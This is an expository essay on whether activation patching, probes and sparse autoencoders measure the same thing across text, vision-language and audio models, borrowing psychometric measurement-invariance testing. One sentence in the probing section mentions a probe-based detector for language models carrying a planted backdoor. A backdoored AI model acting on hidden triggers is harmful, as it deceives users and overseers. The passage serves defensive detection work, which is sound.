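# Testing whether interpretability methods measure the same thing across architectures and modalities

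## What patching, probing and sparse dictionaries measure in a text model

Three methods are especially common in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Activation patching copies an internal activation (the numbers that part of the network computes) from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Probing trains a small classifier to predict a property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers developed the current forms of all three largely on transformers that process text, and now use them on models for images, audio, time series and robot control. Anyone who compares scores across these models assumes that a score means the same thing in each.

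The assumption can fail unnoticed. In a language model, patching the activation at the last token of the prompt is a standard way to find the layers on which an answer depends. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tried this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Patching the last token flipped 0 to 1% of the answers, while patching every position at once flipped 60 to 84%. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, patched whole layers one position at a time in three such models, on a different task, and also got almost no flips. Zhang concluded that the answer signal in the middle layers plays no causal part in the final output, but the rate would also be near zero if a layer mattered a great deal and the patch was applied at the wrong position.

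### Tokens, layers, the residual stream and logits

A text model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a vector of numbers, and these vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's chat assistants, every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

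$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. The results are the logits, one raw score for every possible next token, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit of "Rome", then "Paris" is about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other scores are.

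A text model's answer to the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" appears at a known position and in a known form. Researchers rely on this in much of their everyday interpretability work, usually without mentioning it.

### Activation patching

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter stores its activations.
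2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the stored one from the clean run.

If the output moves from "Rome" back towards "Paris" in the patched run, the overwritten component matters for the answer. To put a number on this, take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run and compute

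$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour completely. If the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

Counting flipped answers misses smaller effects. With these numbers, the top answer changes only when the logit difference crosses zero, which takes an effect of one third. A patch that raised the difference from −2 to −0.5 would have an effect of 0.25 and flip nothing. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns against all-or-nothing metrics in exploratory work. The near-zero results from vision-language models are flip rates, so they may miss such effects. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference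 because transformer components add to the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference. Its effect on a probability is less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

The effect also depends on the prompts, because patching detects only components that handle the difference between the two inputs. In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while replacing the English prompt with an Italian one locates the parts that track the language.

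The result also depends on the direction of patching. The three runs above copy clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run. Suppose an answer needs both components A and B. Restoring A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the answer back, but corrupting A alone has no effect. In each case, one direction of patching gives a zero for a component that is part of the mechanism. Compensation can also be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components replaced about 70% of what a disrupted component had contributed, so only the remaining 30% showed in the output.

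Patching results also depend on how experimenters corrupt the prompt. Some add random noise to the vectors of the key tokens instead of swapping the words. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of the MLP layers on factual recall was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. Noise produced a sharp peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with swaps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches in normal use, though they don't go so far as to call the noise results illusory. A patching score is therefore specific to the method and all the settings used to produce it.

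Several of the usual patching settings come from text models. A word swap needs discrete tokens, which a photograph does not have, and the replacement must have the same number of tokens so that positions line up. Patching at the last position makes sense because a text model produces its answer there. The outcome is a difference between two next-token logits, which a model without a vocabulary does not have. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adapts patching to an image-type transformer that classifies audio from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. It patches each feed-forward module in turn and tracks the logits of the classes "vacuum cleaner" and "rain". The formula carries over easily to class logits, but it cannot establish whether an effect of 0.5 on "vacuum cleaner" is equivalent to an effect of 0.5 on "Paris".

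*Position* (2026) audits the unstated assumptions of interpretability papers. One assumption it lists behind patching is "metric sufficiency", which means that the behavioural metric reflects the causal property of interest. Another is that a patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits. Researchers have at least relied on these assumptions in text models for years. Most patching studies concern text-only models or discrete factual tasks, according to *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

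### Linear probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled inputs, stores the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and fits

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

to predict the label $y$, which might be a part of speech, a sentiment or a true/false value. Only $W$ and $b$ change during training; the model itself stays frozen. For categories, $g$ is usually a softmax, and for a numerical property it simply passes the value through. The score is the accuracy on examples that the probe has not seen. It needs a baseline: 90% means little if 90% of the examples carry the same label.

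High probe accuracy shows that a linear function of the activations predicts the property on that kind of data, but not that the model uses the property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of the estimand, the exact quantity that a method targets. A probe's estimand is decodability, while patching's is the effect of an intervention. Probe accuracy can therefore be the same for a model that computes with a concept and a model whose activations only contain a correlate of it. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the property may be absent or may be present in a form that a linear map cannot recover.

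Researchers often write "the model encodes X" when they have shown only that X is decodable. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models annotate 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers of all kinds. Between 47 and 54% of the claims, depending on how one codes stock phrases, used wording that suggested a stronger causal conclusion than the method supports.

Probes also have default positions in text models. A label such as part of speech belongs to a particular word, so the researcher knows which position to probe. For a property of the whole input, researchers usually probe the last token, where attention can gather information from everything before it. Barez and colleagues describe a detector of this type, which MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for models with a planted backdoor. It projects the residual stream at the final token onto a single direction and separates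 triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random ordinary one.) An image encoder that processes all its patches in parallel has no final token in this sense, so the researcher has to choose another position or average over positions.

A layer chosen for a language model may not suit a multimodal model either. In language models, the upper layers mostly hold abstract meaning. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) reports studies of multimodal models in which the middle layers best captured the overall interaction of image and text, while the upper layers often leaned towards local details or textual biases. A researcher who probes the same late layer in both kinds of model may therefore be measuring different stages of processing.

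### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer code $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the vector from the code:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the dictionary directions, and a feature is one of these directions together with its entry in $z$ on each input. In the standard version, training minimises

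$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises the sum of the code's entries, which drives most of them to zero. The number of nonzero entries, called L0, is the number of features active on that input. Training does not penalise L0 directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Developers usually hold the dictionary directions at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every code entry and lengthening the directions to compensate, without switching off any features.

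A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The codes (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1.41) both rebuild the activation, the second up to rounding, and both have L0 = 2. But the entries sum to 3 in the first and 2.41 in the second, so the penalty favours the second, which uses the diagonal direction. That preference comes from the training objective, not from the model that produced (2, 1). In real dictionaries the objective determines far more, because the directions are also learned. Joshi and colleagues accordingly describe an SAE as one valid factorisation among many, and *Position* lists the unstated assumption that an SAE recovers the model's true feature basis rather than an arbitrary rotation of it.

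Nothing in these formulas is specific to language. Sparse coding owes much to work on natural images in the 1990s, when neuroscientists compared learned image components with cell responses in the visual cortex. The standard settings, however, come from language models. One common variant keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code, and Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for $k$. They also report dictionary sizes of 4 to 8 times the length of the activation vector for the middle layers. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the features can be dead, meaning that they almost never activate. A high share of dead features in an audio model might therefore reflect something about audio, or only a badly chosen $\lambda$.

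A standard check of a sparse dictionary replaces the activation $h$ with its reconstruction $\hat{h}$ inside the model and measures how much performance drops. For a text model, the measure is normally next-token prediction loss. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. An image encoder needs a different loss for the check and something other than text passages for naming features.

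### Mechanism, representation and instrument

A score may differ between two models for any of three reasons. The models may compute the answer in different ways. They may perform the same computation but represent the information along different directions, in different layers or across more positions. Or the method may measure them differently because its settings suit one model but not the other.

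A text model's representation can change while its mechanism stays the same. Suppose we rotate every vector in the residual stream by a matrix $R$ and adjust every component that reads from or writes to the stream, so that an input matrix $W$ becomes $WR^{-1}$. Since $WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$, the components receive the same inputs as before and the model's outputs stay the same (again leaving aside the rescaling steps). Patching the whole vector at a position has exactly the same effect as before, but a probe trained before the rotation fails. For example, if the probe measures the direction (1, 0) and the activation was (2, 0), a quarter turn makes the activation (0, 2) and the probe's reading drops from 2 to 0. A new probe trained on the rotated model recovers the original accuracy. An SAE trained before the rotation fails in the same way as the old probe. Barez and colleagues note that feature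 directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

Representations probably differ between models more often than mechanisms do. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, the claim that separately trained models learn similar algorithms, from strong universality, the claim that their internal representations also converge. Recurring circuits and attention patterns support the weak claim. The evidence for the strong claim comes mostly from similarity metrics whose results have turned out to be fragile.

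Lin and colleagues report that researchers used patching-type experiments to trace factual recall in language models to the middle-layer MLPs, while similar experiments on image generators showed visual concepts such as artistic style spread over many layers of the image-producing network. Image generators may really organise their knowledge that way. But part of the contrast could come from the method, because Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in the middle-layer MLPs of GPT-2 XL depends heavily on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt.

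In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' models, whole-sequence patching shows that the layers affect the answer, so the near-zero score at the last token is due to where the patch was applied. Zhang patched only single positions, so the ambiguity remains for those models and that task. A single score cannot separate the effects of the method from real differences in mechanism and representation, which is necessary to validate the method on a new kind of model.

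## How psychologists test whether a scale means the same in two groups

Psychologists have faced the same difficulty with questionnaires for decades. Nobody can observe extraversion directly, so researchers ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I enjoy going out with friends" and average the answers. If the average is higher in country B than in country A, people in B may be more extraverted. Or going out may be cheaper or more customary in B, so that even reserved people there agree with the statement. In psychologists' terms, the property being measured is the construct and each statement is an item. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its items measure the construct in the same way in every group.

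### The definition and the factor model

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, uses a definition that goes back to Mellenbergh:

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w).$$

Here $x$ stands for a person's answers, $w$ for the person's level on the construct and $v$ for the group. $F$ is the distribution of the answers (how often each possible answer occurs), and the bar means "given". If a questionnaire about extraversion is invariant across countries, then among people with the same level of extraversion, knowing which country they live in does not help to predict their answers. The countries may still differ in average extraversion, in which case their average answers should differ too.

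The definition always refers to a particular grouping. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not be invariant when the researcher also divides them by age.

Since nobody can look up a person's $w$, researchers need a model that connects it to the answers. The usual choice is the factor model, which for a single item is

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon.$$

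- $x$ is a person's answer to the item.
- $\eta$ (eta) is the person's level on the construct, also called the latent level or the factor. "Latent" means unobserved.
- $\lambda$ (lambda) is the loading, the number of points by which the answer rises when $\eta$ rises by one unit.
- $\tau$ (tau) is the intercept, the average answer of people whose $\eta$ is zero.
- $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer, such as a passing mood or a cause that touches only this item.

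Each item has its own intercept and loading, but all the items share $\eta$, so their answers rise and fall together. Researchers estimate the loadings from this shared movement. If $\eta$ has a variance of 1, the covariance between two items (a measure of how strongly they move together) equals the product of their loadings. Suppose the covariance is 0.48 between items 1 and 2, 0.40 between items 1 and 3, and 0.30 between items 2 and 3. The only positive loadings that fit are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Real questionnaires have more than three items, which gives more covariances than loadings, so the data can contradict the model.

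Equally extraverted people in two countries can give different answers if an item's intercept differs between the countries. Suppose the item about going out with friends has a loading of 0.8 in both countries, with an intercept of 2.0 in A and 2.6 in B. People with $\eta = 2$ then give an average answer of 2.0 + 1.6 = 3.6 in A and 2.6 + 1.6 = 4.2 in B. The difference of 0.6 comes entirely from the item.

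Suppose instead that the intercepts are equal but the loading is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. If a training course raises extraversion by one unit in both countries, the answers rise by 0.8 in A and by 0.4 in B. A researcher who compares the raw answers will conclude that the course worked half as well in B.

### Four steps from the same structure to the same score

Researchers test for these problems in a fixed order, each time requiring one more part of the model to be equal across the groups.

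| Step | What must be equal | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and which items load on which factor | The structure of the construct, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | The size of changes and of differences within each group |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The group averages on the construct |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The scores of individuals from different groups |

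Some authors call metric invariance "weak" and scalar invariance "strong". Metric invariance fails in the training course example. In the example with intercepts of 2.0 and 2.6, metric invariance holds but scalar invariance fails, so a researcher could compare the effects of a course in the two countries but not the countries' average extraversion.

Researchers often take metric invariance as permission to compare between groups how the construct relates to another variable, such as age. But this comparison also requires that age affect the answers only through the construct. If older people go out less for reasons unrelated to extraversion, the relation between age and the extraversion score will partly reflect the item about going out rather than extraversion.

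Most studies stop at scalar invariance, because strict invariance is hard to achieve and comparisons of group averages do not require it. Meredith argues that fairness in admissions and employment requires strict invariance. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 60 on a test that has the same intercept and loading in two groups. Two equally able applicants, one from each group, both have an expected score of 55. If random error has a standard deviation of 5 points in one group and 10 in the other, their chances of admission are 16% and 31%.

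Researchers usually carry out these steps by fitting the factor model to all groups at once, a technique called multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. At the configural step, each group has its own loadings, intercepts and error variances. If even this model fits badly, it has the wrong number of factors or lacks a connection between an item and a factor in at least one group. If it fits well, the researchers force the loadings to be equal across groups, refit the model and check how much worse it fits. They then do the same with the intercepts.

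### How much worse is too much

The older way to judge a step is by how much it raises chi-square, a number that grows with the gap between the data and the model's predictions. Adding a restriction never lowers chi-square. If the restriction is true, chi-square rises by about 1 for each parameter the researcher can no longer adjust (each degree of freedom). A much larger rise is evidence against the restriction.

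Meredith's example uses data from 86 women and 71 men who took 12 cognitive tests at about age 53. Meredith's preferred model has three factors and allows some intercepts and error variances to differ between the sexes. Forcing the error variances to be equal raised chi-square by 8.04 for two degrees of freedom, which would happen by chance in about two of every hundred samples. Forcing the intercepts to be equal as well raised it by a further 47.78 for eight degrees of freedom, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a million samples. One of the tests responsible for this second rise measured general knowledge, and Meredith attributed its sex difference to the men in this sample having had more education than the women.

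Chi-square also grows with the number of people. With ten times as many participants, the same mismatch produces a chi-square roughly ten times as large. In a survey of 50,000 people, a difference in loadings too small to matter will fail the test, while in a study of 100 people a serious difference may pass. Researchers therefore prefer fit indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) is

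$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_{\text{model}} - df_{\text{model}}}{\chi^2_{\text{baseline}} - df_{\text{baseline}}},$$

where $df$ is the degrees of freedom and the baseline is a model in which the items have nothing to do with one another. A perfect fit gives 1. If the numerator is 80 for the configural model and the denominator is 2,000, the CFI is 0.96. If equal loadings raise the numerator to 110, the CFI drops to 0.945. The other common index, the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), expresses the misfit per degree of freedom, and there a perfect fit gives 0.

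*A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that a step fails if the CFI falls by 0.01 or the RMSEA rises by 0.01. The drop of 0.015 in the example would therefore violate metric invariance. The rule goes back to Cheung and Rensvold (2002) and Chen (2007), though Chen's limits depended on sample size. They were a CFI drop of 0.01 together with an RMSEA rise of 0.015 for samples of more than 300 people, and 0.005 and 0.01 for smaller samples.

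These limits come from simulations. Cheung and Rensvold generated artificial data for two groups and recorded how 20 fit indices changed when they added equality restrictions. For comparisons of many groups, such as 30 countries, Rutkowski and Svetina proposed looser limits at the metric step, 0.02 for the CFI and 0.03 for the RMSEA. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated data that were not invariant and found that a CFI change of 0.002 worked well as a limit. A CFI drop of 0.005 would therefore pass the usual rule but fail theirs. Anyone who applies one of these limits to a new kind of data is assuming that the new data behave like the simulated data.

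### Anchor items and partial invariance

When a step fails, the cause is often one or two items. Researchers in educational testing call this differential item functioning, which means that people from different groups who have the same ability have different chances of answering a particular question correctly. Meredith suspected that the cause is usually a second ability that the test was not meant to measure. For example, a mathematics question with a long story also tests reading, so pupils who are still learning the language will do worse on it than fluent pupils who are equally good at mathematics.

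Researchers can find such items with the modification index, which estimates how far chi-square would fall if they dropped a single equality restriction. Cheung (2025), in conference slides on invariance testing, traces this approach to a 1989 article by Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén on partial measurement invariance. Under partial invariance, the researcher lets the deviant items have their own loadings or intercepts in each group and keeps the rest equal. The comparison between groups then depends entirely on the items that stay equal, called anchor items.

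The choice of anchors can decide the result. Imagine a scale with three items, each with a loading of 1 in both countries. The average answer in B is 0.6 higher than in A on item 1 and the same as in A on items 2 and 3. If items 2 and 3 are the anchors, people in the two countries are equally extraverted on average, and item 1 is biased upwards by 0.6 in B. If item 1 is the anchor, people in B are more extraverted by 0.6 on average, and items 2 and 3 are biased downwards by 0.6 in B. Both explanations fit the averages perfectly. Most researchers would prefer the one with a single biased item, but the data do not show that the two items that agree are the unbiased ones.

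According to *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, it is unclear how many items have to be equal, and choosing the wrong anchors can bias the comparison. With three or more groups, such as countries, the deviant items can also differ from group to group, so the comparison of Poland with Germany may rest on different items than the comparison of Poland with Austria.

Asparouhov and Muthén's alignment method (2014) automates the choice. It starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts and an average $\eta$ of 0. It then looks for the group averages and spreads that make most items agree closely across groups and leave large differences in only a few. On the three-item scale, it would put the two countries at about the same level and treat item 1 as the exception. The fit is the same as the configural model's, because alignment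 only chooses among descriptions that fit equally well.

None of these methods can detect a bias that affects all the items together. If people in B tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and this adds 0.6 to every answer on the three-item scale, the model still fits perfectly with equal intercepts and an average $\eta$ that is 0.6 higher in B. The scale passes the scalar test, and the bias looks like a difference in extraversion. The tests only compare items with one another, so ruling out a shared bias requires evidence from outside the questionnaire.

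### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

Few psychologists run these tests. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023) searched 426 articles with open data and found 96 that contained a total of 929 comparisons to which the tests applied. The original researchers had tested invariance for only 4% of these comparisons, and Maassen and colleagues could not reproduce any of those tests. They then ran 174 tests where the samples were large enough. Only 26% reached scalar invariance, and 58% failed completely. In nearly half of the comparisons that failed at the configural step, the groups seemed to differ in the number of factors.

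These figures could mean that many published group differences are partly differences in measurement. Critics of invariance testing take them as a sign that the standard is wrong, because a test that most scales fail may be picking up harmless differences.

*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the failure in international surveys to the fact that answer scales have a highest and a lowest possible value. On a scale from 1 to 7, a country with an average of 4 can have a variance of up to 9, but a country with an average of 6.8 cannot have a variance above 1.16, because nearly all answers must be at or near 7. Low variance limits how much the answers to different items can vary together, which lowers the estimated loadings. Two countries can therefore fail the metric test even though people in both understand the items in the same way. The paper concludes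 that a failed test is weak evidence about what the items mean to people, and that a scale that fails can still relate to other variables as theory predicts.

An alternative is to check whether a measure of a construct relates to other variables as theory predicts. Psychologists call these predicted relations the construct's nomological network. For example, if theory predicts more trust in government in countries with less corruption, and the country averages fit that pattern, they count that as evidence that the averages are meaningful.

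*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) applies this approach to an eight-item scale measuring how fair and legitimate people consider their society. Other researchers had concluded from invariance tests in 30 countries that the country averages should not be compared. The new analysis of the same data found the worst fit in the countries with the least varied answers, among them Serbia, Lebanon and Greece, where most people rejected the system. But the raw averages correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's indicators of good government. One of the best items, "Our society needs to be radically restructured", correlated at 0.72 with the same indicators when reverse-scored. The earlier researchers had dropped it, partly because of its invariance statistics.

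The study also tried alignment, which shrank the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and moved Türkiye, Serbia and Greece slightly above India. The raw scores correlated more strongly than the aligned scores with two of the three outside measures. This is not strong evidence against alignment, because the method works best when only a few items function differently across groups, and here it flagged 52% of the loadings and intercepts, about twice the conventional maximum of 25%.

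A statistical version of the objection is that a group average can be meaningful even when the items disagree. On the three-item scale, people in B score higher by 0.6, 0 and 0, an average of 0.2. Some psychometricians regard 0.2 as a meaningful answer for this questionnaire, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. Removing item 1 would change the construct, so a researcher should do that only for a reason from outside the statistics. On this view, disagreement between items makes the comparison less certain but doesn't rule it out. Treating the three items as a sample of possible items gives the difference of 0.2 a standard error of 0.2, so the comparison is legitimate but shows very little.

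Meuleman, Zoltak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that checks against outside variables already assume the comparability they are supposed to show. If country scores are not comparable, neither the presence nor the absence of a correlation between those scores and an outside variable is easy to interpret. India, for example, scored high on the fairness scale and low on good government. The correlation across 30 countries cannot show whether people in India really have more faith in their system than its performance would suggest or use the scale differently.

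Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, accept that a narrow use of multi-group factor analysis can mislead, but argue that a scale can fit its nomological network and still be biased. Suppose four countries have true levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an outside measure matches them exactly. If bias adds 1.2 to the second country's score, the scores become 1, 3.2, 3 and 4. They still correlate at 0.89 with the outside measure, although the second and third countries are now in the wrong order. A good correlation supports the overall pattern much more than it supports a comparison between two particular countries, and with only two groups, a correlation across groups is uninformative.

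The two sides also disagree about how the items relate to the construct. The factor model treats answers as effects of the construct, just as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer. Welzel and colleagues regard the values they study as composites, more like an index of living standards that combines income, housing and health. The parts of a composite need not move together, so the factor model and its tests would not apply. Meuleman and colleagues object that the theoretical case for this view is too weak, and that composites are harder to validate. In a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and two co-authors offered a mathematical proof that non-invariance is an artefact of different group averages on scales with fixed ends. This makes a failed test weaker evidence of a difference in meaning when averages lie near the end of a scale, but it does not apply when the groups'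 averages are near the middle.

How strict a test of invariance needs to be depends on the purpose of the comparison. The strictest standards came from selection for jobs and education, where a biased item can keep a person from getting a place. A researcher who wants to know whether countries with better governments have more contented citizens can tolerate some bias, as long as it is unrelated to the quality of government. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) similarly treats invariance as valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of countries. A claim that one country scores exactly 0.6 higher than another still needs equal intercepts, or some other reason to believe that the items themselves don't contribute to the difference.

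A failed test also does not identify the cause of the failure. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* recommends drawing a diagram of what might influence the answers before choosing a remedy. Suppose the item about going out with friends fails the test when two regions are compared, and one region has a much older population. If age affects how often people go out, even among people who are equally extraverted, the researcher can add age to the model and test again. If the regions then have equal intercepts, the item works the same way in both for people of the same age, and the researcher can keep it.

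## Stating what must stay the same between two networks

A comparison of two networks should start with a written claim, because the claim determines the level of invariance the comparison needs. For example, a researcher might claim that a text model and a vision-language model both retrieve the answer in their middle layers, that fine-tuning strengthens this retrieval equally in both, or that the text model relies on it more. These three claims require progressively stricter invariance.

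The claim should also name the quantity and the instrument, meaning the method with all its settings (input contrast, position, layer, metric and training recipe). Otherwise, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a word like "circuit" or "feature" can refer to different estimands in different papers. Few researchers are this explicit. *Position* reports an audit of ten interpretability papers and a further audit of 30, neither of which found a paper with a section on the assumptions that would make its evidence causal. It proposes that papers state whether the claim is causal, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. Any claim about two models should include invariance among the listed assumptions.

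*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues that a measurement is stable when it agrees across training runs and contexts, so inspecting a single trained network can't establish stability. Models from different training runs can predict new data accurately while appearing to measure different quantities.

### From the claim to the level it needs

The factor model from questionnaire research applies to networks if $x$ is the instrument's score and $\eta$ is the construct, such as how strongly a layer causally affects the answer. The intercept $\tau$ and the loading $\lambda$ may differ between the two networks.

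| Claim | What it needs | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Both models have it | Configural invariance | In one model the score reflects something else |
| The same change has the same effect in both | Metric invariance | The score moves further per unit of the construct in one model |
| Model A has more of it than model B | Scalar invariance | The instrument adds a constant to the scores of one model |
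| Layer 12 has more of it than layer 20 of the same model | A score that rises with the construct in that model | Some layers get high scores for another reason |

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that when configural invariance fails on a questionnaire, either the constructs differ between the groups or different items measure them. Last-token patching in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' vision-language models looks like the second case, so its near-zero score did not justify the claim that the vision-language model lacks the mechanism being tested.

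Suppose fine-tuning raises a layer's patching effect from 0.3 to 0.5 in the text model and from 0.3 to 0.4 in the vision-language model. If the loading is 1 in the text model and 0.5 in the vision-language model, the construct rose by 0.2 in both, so fine-tuning worked equally well. Equal loadings are not enough to support the claim that one model relies on the layer more, because final scores of 0.5 and 0.4 could come from the same amount of the construct if the text model's intercept is 0.1 higher.

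A score can rank the parts of one model without being invariant between models, but it must still rise with the construct, and sometimes it does not. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out a task. Researchers usually measure a circuit's quality by its faithfulness, the extent to which it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when the experimenter replaces the signals from everything outside it. But those replacements also change the conditions in which the remaining components work. Geng and colleagues made controlled edits to known circuits and found that, of two circuits of equal size, faithfulness can favour the one that reproduces the behaviour less well. The same misranking occurred in real runs of automated circuit discovery.

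Rankings can also be more stable than score levels. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had language models from several providers score company documents on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The models' rankings correlated at only 0.52 on average. Averaging over providers made the rankings more stable for most measures, but score levels still depended on which models were included. This study used models to measure documents, whereas interpretability methods measure the models themselves. If an interpretability method showed the same pattern, its results would support claims about order but not about amount.

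### Respondents, items and anchors

To test any of this with a factor model, a researcher has to decide what corresponds to the people and what to the questions.

Inputs are the easiest respondents to collect, and a thousand prompts give a thousand of them. Each prompt gets a score from each item, the two models are the two groups, and $\eta$ is how much a layer matters on that prompt. But the results apply only to the two models that processed the prompts, much as one would learn little about Poland and Germany by asking one Pole and one German a thousand questions.

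A network's components can also be the respondents, such as the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, each of which several methods can score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a similar design for automatic descriptions of SAE features in two language models. It treats the features as the objects measured, and choices such as the text corpus and the model that writes the descriptions as sources of error. Together, those choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture did. However, components depend on one another. When an experimenter disrupts one head, a backup head may take over, which changes both heads' scores at once. The 144 heads therefore carry less information than 144 unrelated people would, and the standard analysis, which assumes independent respondents, gives standard errors that are too small.

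A claim about "text transformers" or "vision-language models" in general needs whole models as respondents. Behavioural testers have many to choose from, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, count more than 4,500 on one public leaderboard. Patching is more laborious, and Zhang's study of vision-language models covered three. Many of the available models also share training data and design. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats model families as a working grouping rather than a random sample from all possible families. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that the usual statistics for factor models may not apply to language models as they do to people, and that scaling parameters, which are not capabilities, can affect much of the variation in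 benchmark scores. If the vision-language models in a study are mostly larger than the text models, a difference caused by size could look like one caused by architecture.

The items could be several contrast templates, several metrics or several methods.

- **Templates** are closest to questionnaire items. "The Eiffel Tower is in" against "The Colosseum is in" is one item, and a differently worded pair is another.
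- **Metrics** such as the logit difference and the flip rate are easy to add, but if they come from the same patch, they share its errors and will agree even when the patch is wrong.
- **Methods** such as patching and probing share fewer errors. They also have different estimands, so they may disagree because they measure different constructs.

An anchor has to work the same way in both models. Text-only templates are the natural candidates, because a vision-language model also accepts plain text and both models can therefore take the same input. The models' behaviour on these templates still needs checking, since training on images may have changed how the vision-language model handles text.

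A sentence and a waveform share no such items. Suppose three text contrasts have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and three audio contrasts have loadings of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. Whether the loadings count as equal depends on which audio contrast the researcher pairs with which text contrast, and the data don't determine the pairing. Methods are easier to pair than contrasts, because an experimenter can patch or remove a layer in both models. But the effect of patching a layer still depends on the contrast, so using methods as the items doesn't remove the mismatch between the inputs.

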